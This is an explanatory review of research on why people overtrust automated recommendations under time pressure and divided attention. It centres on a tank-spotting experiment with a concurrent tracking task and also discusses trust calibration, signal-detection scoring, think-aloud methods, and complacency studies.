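# Time pressure and divided attention as causes of overtrust in automated recommendations

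## Recommendations, supporting information and the operator with two tasks

An automated decision aid is a machine that examines data and recommends a choice to a person, who can accept or refuse it. People use such aids in defence, aviation, healthcare and industrial process control. No aid is right every time, so the person's power to refuse is a safeguard. Psychologists who study automation have long worried that people do not use this power. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They present this as a case of people trusting automation when they should not have. Overtrust is harder to diagnose when the person had little time or another task to do, since a busy operator might follow a machine without particularly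 trusting it.

Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, built a laboratory task in which participants do two jobs at once, each on its own computer. On one, the participant uses a joystick to keep a randomly drifting target in the centre of a box. The other shows a satellite image of terrain that may contain a tank. Beside the image, an automated aid displays a verdict, such as "Tank Present", and often a few lines of explanation, such as that it has analysed traffic patterns and found that they resemble those of hostile forces. The participant has 15 seconds to answer whether a tank is present, and the target keeps drifting during that time.

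### Reasons and evidence

The participant can look at the verdict, the lines of explanation or the image. The verdict is the automated recommendation. The lines of explanation are supporting information, which is anything the machine shows about how or why it reached its recommendation. The image is raw evidence, which a person could use to decide without the machine.

Someone who reads the reasons for a recommendation has often not checked the recommendation itself. A line about traffic patterns describes an analysis whose data are not on the screen, so the participant cannot test it. In Lehman's task the lines always agreed with the verdict, so when the verdict was wrong, the lines were wrong too. Only the image could reveal the error, so a participant who read every word had no better grounds for refusing bad advice than one who stopped after "Tank Present".

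Other displays give reasons that the reader can check. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with an aid recommending one. The fuller display listed the environmental factors that the aid had taken into account, and the map showed symbols for those factors along each vehicle's route. Reading the reasons could therefore be a step towards checking the evidence, though participants still had to look at the map to complete the check.

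### Trust, acceptance and checking

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Reliability is the share of the machine's recommendations that are correct, and overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants. Acceptance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation, whether or not the person trusts the machine.

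Two further terms concern what the operator does or fails to do before accepting a recommendation. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it too seldom, and performance fails as a result. It also reports the objection that the last part defines the behaviour by its assumed outcome. The objection seems right, because an operator who never glances at a gauge is equally complacent when the gauge happens to be correct. Automation bias means letting a recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It can produce errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, where the operator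 follows the machine despite signs that it is wrong.

In ordinary cases, one of these terms can apply when another does not. Suppose an operator correctly believes that a tank-spotting aid is right 60% of the time, and tanks appear in half the images. The target on her other screen has slid out of its box, and she has spent 12 seconds recovering it. She has had time for only one glance at the image and could not tell whether it showed a tank. With three seconds left, she follows the aid's recommendation and presses "Tank", because a 60% chance of being right is better than the 50% she would get by guessing. There is no tank, so she has accepted wrong advice. "Automation bias" describes this fairly well, because she used the recommendation in place of her own search. She did not overtrust the aid, because her estimate of its reliability was correct. Whether she was complacent depends on whether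 she could have spared more time for the image, given how much the tracking task mattered.

Conversely, a person can overtrust an aid without accepting its advice if they think it is infallible but still prefer to make their own decisions.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's account allows for such cases because it treats trust as one step in a sequence that leads to behaviour. In this sequence, which they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, and reliance on the machine is a behaviour that also depends on workload, self-confidence and the operator's grasp of the situation. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but do not have time to engage it. It seems plausible that lack of time could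 also have the opposite effect and lead people to accept advice that they do not much trust.

Calibration is the fit between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an aid improves from 60% to 90% reliability and the operator's trust barely rises, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An operator with low temporal specificity trusts a sensor as much when fog degrades it as in clear weather.

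The specificity of supporting information matters a good deal. An operator whose trust in a 90% reliable aid is well calibrated on average still doesn't know which one recommendation in ten to refuse. To identify it, she needs information that varies from case to case, such as the raw evidence or an explanation of how the aid reached that recommendation. Lee and See call the latter "process" information, which they distinguish from information about the aid's past performance or its designers' purpose.

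### Short of time, or short of attention

The tracking task on Lehman's first screen comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified cockpit simulation that Comstock and Arnegard (1992) created at NASA. Much of the research on busy operators uses some version of it. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe its four tasks, which the operator normally performs all at once:

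- In system monitoring, the operator watches a row of lights and presses the matching button when one comes on.
- In communications, a recorded voice gives instructions to tune a particular radio to a particular frequency.
- In tracking, a circle drifts at random across a grid and the operator steers it back towards a central square.
- In resource management, two fuel tanks drain steadily and the operator holds each at 2,000 units by switching pumps on and off, some of which fail without warning.

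People who are not pilots can learn the tasks quickly, which is much of the battery's appeal. Experimenters can also adjust the load, for instance by making the circle drift faster, and can automate some of the tasks. Lehman used only the tracking task, from the version that Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues (2011) documented for NASA in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software*. Tracking requires more constant visual attention than the other tasks. A light on the monitoring panel stays lit for a set period, so the operator can look away briefly and still respond to it, but the circle keeps drifting, and every glance elsewhere risks letting it move further from the centre.

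Time pressure means having less time for a decision than it would take to examine everything relevant. Attentional overload means that concurrent tasks together demand more attention than the operator can give. Suppose that searching an image takes 12 seconds and reading the supporting information takes five. An operator with a 15-second limit and no other task is two seconds short because of the time limit. If the limit is 30 seconds but a tracking task needs her eyes half the time, she again has 15 seconds for the image and the text. The shortage now comes from the second task, and she also has to find her place again each time she looks back. Overload can also occur without a deadline. Someone who is listening for a frequency while working out which pump has failed may run her eyes over a line of text and take in none of it.

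An experimenter can separate time pressure from divided attention by shortening the time limit for people with a single task, or by adding a second task while leaving ample time. Lehman's task combined the two, and Lehman gives the competing visual demands and the short trials as separate reasons why participants may not have taken in the supporting information.

Time pressure and divided attention do not fully determine what a person does. Hart argues in *Crew Workload Strategies in Advanced Cockpits* that people actively manage their time and effort, aiming for acceptable performance at a comfortable level of work. If so, an operator who leaves an explanation unread may be overloaded or may have decided to skip it.

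### Two descriptions of transparency

A transparency display adds supporting information to a recommendation, and "higher transparency" means more of that information. Designers deciding what to add usually start from one of two models.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorts the information by subject. A robot may need to convey its purpose, its current task and progress, its understanding of its surroundings, and the principles by which it analyses data, which Lyons calls the analytical model. (He adds two categories for what the robot registers about its human partner: who is responsible for what, and whether the person is tired or overloaded.) His example of the analytical model is a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite imagery with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this and also knows that someone has compromised the ground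 sensors has a good reason to take manual control. The explanation is useful because the operator has a fact that the robot lacks. Lehman based the tank aid's explanations on the analytical model, but participants had no outside knowledge of traffic patterns or metal readings to check them against.

Lyons expected training to convey much of the analytical model, and warned that displays with too much information could confuse and frustrate users.

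In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort the information by the kind of understanding it supports. They adapt the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty. "Tank Present" would sit at level 1, the line about traffic patterns at level 2, and an estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong roughly at level 3.

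Experimenters often combine these levels, so a high-transparency display contains all of them. Chen and colleagues did not require this. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not the reasons. They also expected extra information to add to workload. Nor did they expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that makes an aid's unreliability clear should lower trust in it.

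### Scoring acceptance

Chen and colleagues score how operators respond to advice using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells two kinds of event apart. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and overriding it with the right answer is a correct rejection. They add a category for rejecting wrong advice but then making a different mistake, which can happen whenever there are more than two options.

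Their scoring table also has a column for trust, which labels every accepted wrong suggestion "overtrust". This treats accepting advice as the same thing as trusting the aid, which is an attitude. An operator may know that an aid is 90% reliable and accept all its advice. If the aid is right on nine trials and wrong on the tenth, the table counts her trust as calibrated on the first nine and as overtrust on the last, though her opinion of the aid has not changed. The hits and false alarms are a sound record of behaviour, but researchers have to measure trust separately.

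The behavioural record is most useful when the researcher counts right and wrong advice separately. The invented figures below describe three operators who each receive 400 recommendations from an aid that is right 75% of the time. The operators choose between only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the correct answer.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 300) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 400) | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
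|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 240 (80%) | 40 (40%) | 300 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Agrees more | 273 (91%) | 60 (60%) | 313 | 1.1 | −0.80 |
| Discriminates better | 273 (91%) | 23 (23%) | 350 | 2.1 | −0.30 |

The last two columns come from standard formulas. H is the proportion of right advice accepted, F is the proportion of wrong advice accepted, and z converts a proportion to a standard normal score. The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) increases as the operator gets better at telling right advice from wrong. The bias measure c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] becomes more negative as the operator becomes more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

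The operator who agrees more makes 13 more correct decisions than the baseline operator, although she is no better at spotting errors. She gains because the aid is usually right, but she also accepts 50% more wrong recommendations. In a study that reported only overall accuracy, this would look like an improvement. The operator who discriminates better accepts just as many correct recommendations and far fewer wrong ones.

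Real displays can produce a mixture of the two patterns. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes earlier vehicle-assignment experiments in which higher transparency helped participants tell right advice from wrong, but also made them more willing to agree with advice in general. Most of the benefit came from accepting right advice more often, and less came from rejecting wrong advice more often.

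## A tracking and tank-spotting experiment, and what its participants reported

Lehman ran the tank-spotting experiment for a master's thesis in psychology at Old Dominion University. He wanted to know how an aid's reliability and the amount of supporting information it displays jointly affect people's trust in it and their willingness to hand work over to it. Time pressure and divided attention were part of the setting, but he did not vary either. He turned to them afterwards to explain why the supporting information had made almost no difference.

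### Sixty images in twelve blocks

Sixty-three undergraduates took part. Lehman discarded the data of one who answered a phone during the session and another whose computer froze, which left 61. None had military experience. Each played an analyst searching satellite images of Afghanistan for old Russian tanks. Lehman told 30 of them that the aid had been right 60% of the time in the past, and the other 31 that it had been right 90% of the time. The aid then performed at the stated rate.

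Each participant worked through 12 blocks of five images. In four blocks, the aid showed only its verdict. In another four, it added two lines of supporting information, one naming an analysis and one giving its result, such as "Traffic patterns are similar to those identified as hostile movement patterns". In the remaining four, it added four lines, which also covered an analysis of metallic signatures.

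Each image appeared after a three-second blank screen and stayed up for 15 seconds. At any point during that time, the participant could click "Tank", "No Tank" or "Delegate". Feedback on the answer appeared immediately, but the next image did not come until the time was up. Delegating gave the aid the current image and every image left in the block, so it was a bigger step than following the aid's advice, which a participant could do on any image by clicking the recommended answer. The joystick tracking continued throughout the block, and the instructions described it as the primary task.

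After each block, participants rated six statements about the aid from 1 to 12, such as "I can rely on the tank spotting aid to function properly." The trust score came from these ratings. At the end of the session, participants filled in a short written questionnaire.

### Trust and delegation

Reliability had a large effect on trust. The average score was 9.49 with the 90% aid and 6.92 with the 60% aid. Trust was similar in the two groups at first and diverged over the session, so participants were probably responding to the aid's performance as well as the figure Lehman had given them. The amount of supporting information had no significant effect on trust, either alone or in combination with reliability.

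The scale cannot show whether 9.49 was too much trust, because no point on it corresponds to an aid that is right 90% of the time, and two of its six statements concern how well the participant understands the aid. The scores do show that participants could still tell a good aid from a poor one while busy with a joystick. That counts a little against the idea that busy operators trust machines indiscriminately.

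Lehman also compared trust scores from later in the session, when participants had had time to calibrate. Trust fell slightly as the supporting information increased. He suggests this happened because a four-line display showed participants more false statements when the aid was wrong. That is hard to reconcile with his view that participants did not read the lines, since false statements can only lower the trust of someone who reads them. The order of the blocks may also explain some of the difference, because the verdict-only scores came from block 9 and the four-line scores from block 7, and trust was rising over the session, at least among people with the better aid.

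Participants rarely delegated. The thesis's figures imply that 26 of the 61 ever did so, and that on average they gave up control about 11% of the time. Neither reliability nor supporting information had a significant effect on delegation. None of Lehman's five predictions about trust and delegation held.

The participants' comments suggest why they kept control. One wrote that delegating "felt like giving up". Another refused to delegate because they considered a 10% failure rate unacceptable if lives were at risk, and a few believed they were more accurate than the aid. Twenty-two participants ran out of time on at least one image, and 14 on more than one, although they could have avoided the error of not answering by pressing "Delegate".

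### How often people followed wrong advice

Delegation is a poor measure of acceptance because someone could follow every recommendation without ever pressing "Delegate". A better measure is how often participants gave the same answer as the aid, which Lehman also recorded. This agreement correlated with trust (r = 0.60), whereas delegation did not correlate significantly with it (r = 0.14).

The correlation between trust and agreement could arise even if no one took the aid's advice. Two participants who ignored the aid and judged 80% of the images correctly would still agree with it at different rates if one had the 90% aid and the other the 60% aid. The first would agree with it on 74% of images (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), and the second on only 56%. The first would probably also trust the aid more, having seen it succeed more often, so trust and agreement would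 be correlated. Lehman pooled the two groups and does not report the correlation within each.

The thesis does not report separate agreement rates for right and wrong recommendations, or agreement rates for each display. This is the most serious gap for anyone using the experiment as evidence of overtrust or automation bias, because both concern what people do when the machine is wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how much participants relied on the aid. They identified about 79% of the images correctly. If they had all followed the aid every time, the average across the two groups would have been about 75%. People may have followed the 90% aid almost blindly, while those with the 60% aid did slightly better than it by using their own eyes, but the result is equally consistent with people in both groups relying mostly on their own eyes.

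Such an average can hide increased reliance on wrong recommendations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when explanations came with them, but their decisions became no more accurate overall. When the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones, much of the additional reliance was on the wrong ones. Something similar could have happened in Lehman's experiment without showing in the published figures. Even a full breakdown would have provided only rough estimates for the better aid, which gave each participant just six wrong recommendations in the whole session, or about two for each type of display.

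### The 15-second budget

Lehman attributes the weak effect of supporting information mainly to the competing visual demands and the short trials, and suggests that participants may have read only the verdict. He bases this partly on their comments. One participant described scanning each quarter of the image for about three seconds, which would leave about three seconds of the 15-second trial for both the tracking task and the text. Another reported counting to 15 to avoid running out of time, which probably made reading even harder.

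The two-line display contains 16 words and the four-line display about 30. They take about 4 and 7.5 seconds to read at four words a second, a fairly ordinary pace for silent reading. The participant who had three seconds left could not have finished either, even by ignoring the joystick. Reading all four lines would have left 7.5 seconds for the image, enough for two and a half of its four quarters, and no time for tracking. Since only the image could show an error, reading the reasons would have left this participant less able to check the recommendation.

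But this was probably an extreme case, because a search takes the full 12 seconds only when there is no tank or the tank is in the last quarter. Participants took about 7.8 seconds on average to respond, roughly half the time available. Adding 4 seconds for the two-line display gives 11.8 seconds, comfortably within the limit, while adding 7.5 seconds for the four-line display gives 15.3, just over it.

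Those reading times also apply only to someone seeing the text for the first time. The aid used the same stock sentences throughout, with traffic patterns described as "similar to" or "unlike" hostile ones and the metallic signature as exceeding or not meeting the minimum. These sentences accompanied 40 of the 60 images, so after a few images a participant could have recognised them at a glance.

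Participants had quite a lot of spare time between images. Each image and the blank screen before it took 18 seconds, so a participant who answered after 7.8 seconds had about 10 seconds left to watch the target. A caption in the thesis also describes the tracking-only version of the cockpit software as its "low workload setting". But participants may have answered early because they wanted to get back to the target, in which case the tracking task itself created the spare time. Some participants also clearly struggled, since they missed answers. Lehman had left out a countdown bar for technical reasons, so participants had to guess how much time remained, and some may have hurried when they did not need to.

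### Did participants skip the reasons?

Lehman had no comparison group that worked without the tracking task or with more time, so he could not show that divided attention or time pressure caused people to skip the supporting information. He also did not measure workload or record where people looked. He does recommend eye tracking, which Wright and colleagues had already used to study a similar question.

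Response times could have indicated whether people read the four extra lines, since people who did should have taken longer to answer than when they saw only a verdict. Lehman recorded response times but does not report them separately for each display.

The only direct evidence about reading counts against his explanation. The final questionnaire listed four lines of text and asked which had not appeared during the study. About 74% of participants, or 45 people, answered correctly. A random guess had a one in four chance of being right, so if everyone who did not know the answer guessed at random, about 65% of participants knew it.

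So most participants had probably read the lines at some point, but they may not have kept reading them. The instruction sheet had shown an example of the four-line text before the experiment began, and one careful reading of it might have been enough to pass. The question also had a flaw that could have misled careful readers. The intended answer was a line about vehicle weight, but strictly speaking, another of the options had not appeared either. It described a metallic signature that "does not exceed" the minimum requirement, whereas the aid's wording was "does not meet".

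A check during the task would reveal more about people's reading habits. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers hid an attention test inside an AI's explanations. Participants did not notice it, and further analysis indicated that the vast majority had not read every explanation in detail. The researchers admit they hid the test too well. They also found that people who looked at the explanations for only a few seconds still took the task seriously.

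Some comments in Lehman's study suggest that participants at least noticed how much text there was. One wrote, "At first it seemed as though the shortest descriptions were the most accurate". Another had the opposite reaction: "I was more likely to agree with it when it gave more information". Neither reaction requires any reading, because the number of lines is visible at a glance. A third comment, "I still based my responses on the analysis", is ambiguous. Lehman takes "the analysis" to mean the recommendation, but it could mean the supporting lines, several of which began with "Conducted analysis of".

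The main problem with the overload explanation is that we would expect supporting information to have a weak effect even without overload. The supporting lines always agreed with the verdict, so they could not expose an error. Because feedback followed every answer, a participant with unlimited time could have discovered this within a few blocks and then had no reason to keep reading. Even participants who read every line would have had little reason to change how much they trusted the aid or how often they delegated.

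The lines could have mattered if they had carried some independent information. For example, the analysis of metallic signatures might sometimes have indicated a tank when the analysis of traffic patterns indicated none. Such a conflict would have given participants a reason to look harder at the image, and if they had not responded to it, that would have been decent evidence that they were not reading the lines.

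### What people can report afterwards

The experiment did not record gaze or vary workload, so the case for overload rests mainly on what participants wrote at the end. Lehman counted 32 who reported using the aid's recommendation. The questionnaire asked about their strategies for each task, how they felt about delegating, and whether they had other comments, but not whether they had followed the recommendation or read the lines below it. Others may therefore have used the recommendation without mentioning it. The count also doesn't show how the 32 used it. Some may have searched the image first and consulted the aid only if they were unsure, while others may have read the recommendation first and then looked for a tank in the image to confirm it.

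The comment most relevant to overtrust came from a participant who had trusted the aid more in the moment "because I wasn't able to give my full attention". The overload explanation predicts this effect, but "trusted" might mean that the participant thought better of the aid, or only that they went along with it. The trust scores do not show which, because participants gave them between blocks, when they were not under pressure.

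The participant's "because" is also uncertain, since people can often say accurately what they did but are less reliable about why. The participant knew that they had been busy and had relied on the aid, but had to infer that the first caused the second. An outsider who had seen the same session might have made the same inference. Everyone had first practised tank spotting on ten images without the tracking task, which gave them a limited basis for comparison.

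Memory is another limitation, because participants answered the questionnaire after judging 60 images. They could describe a general approach, such as scanning by quarters, but could hardly say whether they had read the text on the 23rd image or behaved differently on the images where the aid was wrong. People also have trouble reporting what they did not notice. For example, a participant may have stopped looking at the supporting lines after the third block without being aware of it.

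These reports are still useful. The account of scanning by quarters is specific, and other measurements could confirm it. Unlike response times alone, it also shows that at least one participant had a deliberate plan for the 15 seconds, and that the plan left almost no time for reading.

### Thinking aloud while busy

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. This avoids many errors of memory and links each remark to a particular moment. In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) tested whether talking while working changes what people do.

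The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation and count only the first two as thinking aloud. At level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, such as the intermediate steps of a sum. At level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, such as an image. At level 3, they give reasons or describe feelings, which means retrieving or constructing thoughts that the task did not call for. A tank spotter who murmurs "nothing top left" is at level 2. If she adds that she is following the aid because the target is drifting, she is at level 3.

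Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a review by Fox and colleagues, who found across 47 studies that thinking aloud at the first two levels slowed people down but did not otherwise affect their performance. In another 27 studies, where participants also explained themselves (level 3), verbalising did change performance. Giving reasons for skipping an explanation or accepting a recommendation is also level 3, so a researcher who asks for them during the task may get a different decision from the one the participant would have made in silence.

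All the studies in that review had participants do one task at a time. Hertzum and Holmegaard knew of no earlier work on thinking aloud while a secondary task interrupts the main one, so they ran their own experiment. Thirty-two people tried to break four-digit codes, as in the game Mastermind, and half of them thought aloud. For half the codes, participants had 25 seconds to make each guess. For most codes, a sound, a visual signal or both interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. They had five seconds to acknowledge each interruption, then matched two figures by shape or colour and returned to the code.

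The time limit reduced success at breaking the codes by similar amounts in both groups, from 62% to 38% among people working normally and from 72% to 44% among those thinking aloud. Hertzum and Holmegaard suggest that talking is a problem under time pressure only when people have just enough time to finish in silence. With plenty of time they would finish even while talking, and with far too little they would fail either way.

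People who were thinking aloud took 3.71 seconds to respond to interruptions, compared with 3.38 seconds for the others. Talking also affected the main task, but the effect depended on the type of interruption. When the signals were purely visual, the people thinking aloud solved 63% of the codes and the others only 39%. So thinking aloud can both slow people down and improve their performance when they have two tasks, and either effect means the researcher is no longer observing quite the behaviour she wanted to study.

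It is hard to say how far this applies to tank spotting. Hertzum and Holmegaard's interruptions were intermittent, whereas Lehman's target drifted constantly, so a delay of a third of a second in switching tasks might matter more in Lehman's task. Thinking aloud also cannot capture steps that practice has made automatic, because people no longer attend to them. Glancing at the verdict and ignoring the text could easily become such a step over the course of 60 images.

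To avoid these problems, participants can work in silence and then think aloud while watching a recording of their work. Hertzum and Holmegaard note that this seems to give valid reports for short tasks, though it doubles the length of the session. It would have suited Lehman's experiment well because each block lasted only 90 seconds, and participants could have talked through a replay of each block before starting the next.

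### Clinicians who thought aloud with AI advice

Several researchers have recorded people thinking aloud while considering a machine's advice, though in calmer conditions than Lehman's. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to each decide how to treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by adjusting intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinicians had no AI advice for one patient. For the other three, an AI recommended a treatment, first with no explanation, then with a chart of the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation, and finally with a ranking of alternative treatments.

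The explanations affected clinicians' opinions of the AI more than their treatment choices. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful when it showed the data that influenced its recommendation than when it gave only the recommendation. But they chose the treatment it recommended about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. Without AI advice, they chose what it would have recommended 33% of the time. Every clinician saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the change in ratings.

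The recordings show that clinicians paid attention to the explanations, although those figures alone might suggest they had not. Twelve of the 24 "negotiated" with the AI, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but not on drugs, or by agreeing with a treatment but postponing it. One clinician read the AI's explanation and checked its reasoning, asking why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would be a reason to give fluids. The clinician could not find a good answer and rejected the advice. When an explanation does not change people's choices, a researcher can conclude little from that about whether they read it.

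Seven clinicians made all their decisions without apparent influence from the AI. In three of their 21 decisions, they did not mention its recommendation in the think-aloud recordings, although they knew it was there and may have looked at it without saying so.

Three more clinicians either adopted the AI's recommendation completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were. One who felt ambivalent about a patient decided, "We can do what the AI recommends", but confidently dismissed its advice about another patient. The researchers put only two people in their "Trust" group, whose members accepted at least part of every recommendation. They based this label on behaviour, not a questionnaire. That matters because clinicians may accept advice for reasons other than trust. The ambivalent clinician did so out of uncertainty about the patient and expressed no particular faith in the AI.

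The recordings also contain some evidence that explanations take effort. Clinicians found cases harder when the AI displayed alternative treatments than when they had no AI. One described spending "a little bit more mental energy" on guessing where a recommendation had come from. The clinicians had no second task or short deadline. They might have been less willing to make that effort if they also had to track a target, but the study did not test this.

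A more recent study has similar strengths and limitations. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians training in critical care to plan treatment for four complicated sepsis cases, three of them with some form of AI support. The AI might point out unusual features of the case, estimate a risk, or report what other clinicians had done for similar patients. The researchers noted when each physician engaged with each piece of information and what happened to their reasoning next. They found that different pieces had different effects, such as resolving a contradiction or prompting the physician to consider an alternative. But they had asked the physicians to explain their thinking as if to trainees shadowing them, which may well have led them to read the supporting information more carefully than they would alone on a busy ward.

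A small pilot by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did involve time pressure. Participants thought aloud as they checked factual claims with the help of an AI, which gave a verdict, an explanation and the documents it had used. The first three participants had no time limit, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim, and the next two participants paid more attention to the AI.

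Time pressure may have drawn participants away from the raw evidence and towards the AI, but the pilot cannot show what the time limit did, because it had only five participants and Warren and colleagues changed the question at the same time. The first three participants had to decide whether a claim was true, while the last two had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The new question itself directed attention to the AI, and the researchers intended both changes to have that effect.

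### The missing combination

No published study appears to have asked people to think aloud while judging automated recommendations and doing a second task. The closest is probably *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning*, in which people sat in a simulated car that drove itself in a convoy and thought aloud while doing a memory task with letters. As the memory task became harder, they talked more about the letters and less about the traffic around them.

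The result fits the idea that a second task takes attention away from whatever the automation is handling. But talking and remembering letters both rely on words, so participants may have kept noticing other cars but had less chance to mention them. The car also made no recommendations, so the study could not test whether people read the reasons for them.

Such studies are scarce, and a good reason used to be that they were expensive, because someone had to transcribe and classify every remark. Language-processing software has made this less of an obstacle. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to transcribe and classify the remarks of 640 people who thought aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles. With the same tools, a researcher could repeat Lehman's experiment with and without the joystick and have several hundred participants comment on replays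 of their own decisions.

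## The view that overload takes attention away from checking

Lehman suspected that tracking a target while searching an image left his participants too little attention for the supporting information. His experiment could not test this, but an influential theory of automation errors makes it plausible. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

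According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias also depends on attention, although it had looked more like a fault of judgement, similar to the mental shortcuts people take in other decisions. A tank spotter who accepts a wrong "No Tank" verdict without searching the image shows automation bias, and a pilot who doesn't notice that an automatic monitor has missed a drop in oil pressure shows complacency. On this view, they made much the same mistake, because both were attending to something else and didn't check the raw evidence.

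The review also found that experts are prone to both problems, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If people relied too much on machines only because they did not know that machines make mistakes, telling them so should help. A limit on attention would remain however well they understood the machine. The findings are at best suggestive of such a limit, since habits also persist despite instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey do not claim that workload explains everything, and in their model the characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation all interact.

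### From a busy operator to a missed error

Lehman's participant can see the consequences of neglecting the drifting target within seconds, but she usually sees none when she skips checking the aid, because the aid is right 90% of the time. So over time she looks at the target more and checks the aid less.

Checking less can then make the aid seem better than it is. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that nobody tells the operator about errors she misses. If she checks every recommendation, she finds an error about once in every 10 recommendations. If she checks only a fifth of them, she finds one about once in every 50, which gives her even less reason to check. Eventually the aid makes a serious error on a case she has not checked.

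How often an operator looks also matters when the raw evidence is a gauge rather than a still image. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for 10 seconds and then returns to normal. An operator who glances at it every 10 seconds will always see the fault. One who glances every 20 seconds will see about half of these faults, and one who glances every 40 seconds about a quarter. An operator who gets gradually busier could therefore go from seeing every fault to missing most of them without changing her opinion of the automation.

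This gradual decline had little chance to occur in Lehman's experiment, because the feedback revealed the aid's errors whether or not participants had checked, and the images took only 18 minutes in total. If overload explains his results, it probably acted immediately, by forcing participants to choose where to look.

### Monitoring alone and monitoring while busy

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

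The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

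That contrast is the best evidence for the overload view. People who only had to monitor the machine could keep finding its failures, which shows that the failures were visible. They did so even though such a dull job might have been expected to make them lose concentration and leave everything to the machine. Detection suffered only when people also had manual tasks.

The experiment also shows that the manual tasks were not enough to cause the problem. People with the changing routine had the same tracking and fuel management to do, and they detected far more failures. If the manual tasks had exhausted everyone's attention, both groups should have done badly. People with the changing routine must have found some attention for monitoring, perhaps at the expense of their other tasks. It seems that load made the tasks compete for attention and that people's expectations of the routine helped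 determine which tasks received it.

The groups differed in whether the system's reliability changed, and some participants in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor. The result therefore does not quite show that people neglect an automated system because it is good. The danger may be that the system is predictable. When a system performs the same way for 20 minutes, whether well or badly, an operator can settle into a pattern of looking, and a sudden change in performance may disturb that pattern.

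*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* supports the idea that such a pattern could develop without a deliberate decision. A connectionist model is a network of simple units, usually with connections whose strength changes with experience. This one reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of changing reliability, making the task more complex, and handing control back to the operator from time to time. A successful simulation shows only that a process could produce the behaviour, but it means that complacency need not involve an opinion about the machine.

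### When two tasks need the eyes

So far, attention has figured as a single supply that tasks use up. Multiple-resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed, instead divides it into several supplies. Two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same one. In its later form the theory distinguishes tasks in four ways:

- by stage, with perceiving and thinking on one side and responding on the other
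- by sense, which for most purposes means sight or hearing
- by type of vision, either the focal vision that picks out detail or the ambient vision that helps people orient themselves
- by code, meaning whether the material is spatial or verbal

The theory predicts that two visual tasks will interfere with each other more than a visual task and an auditory one. A driver should therefore find spoken directions easier to follow than written ones.

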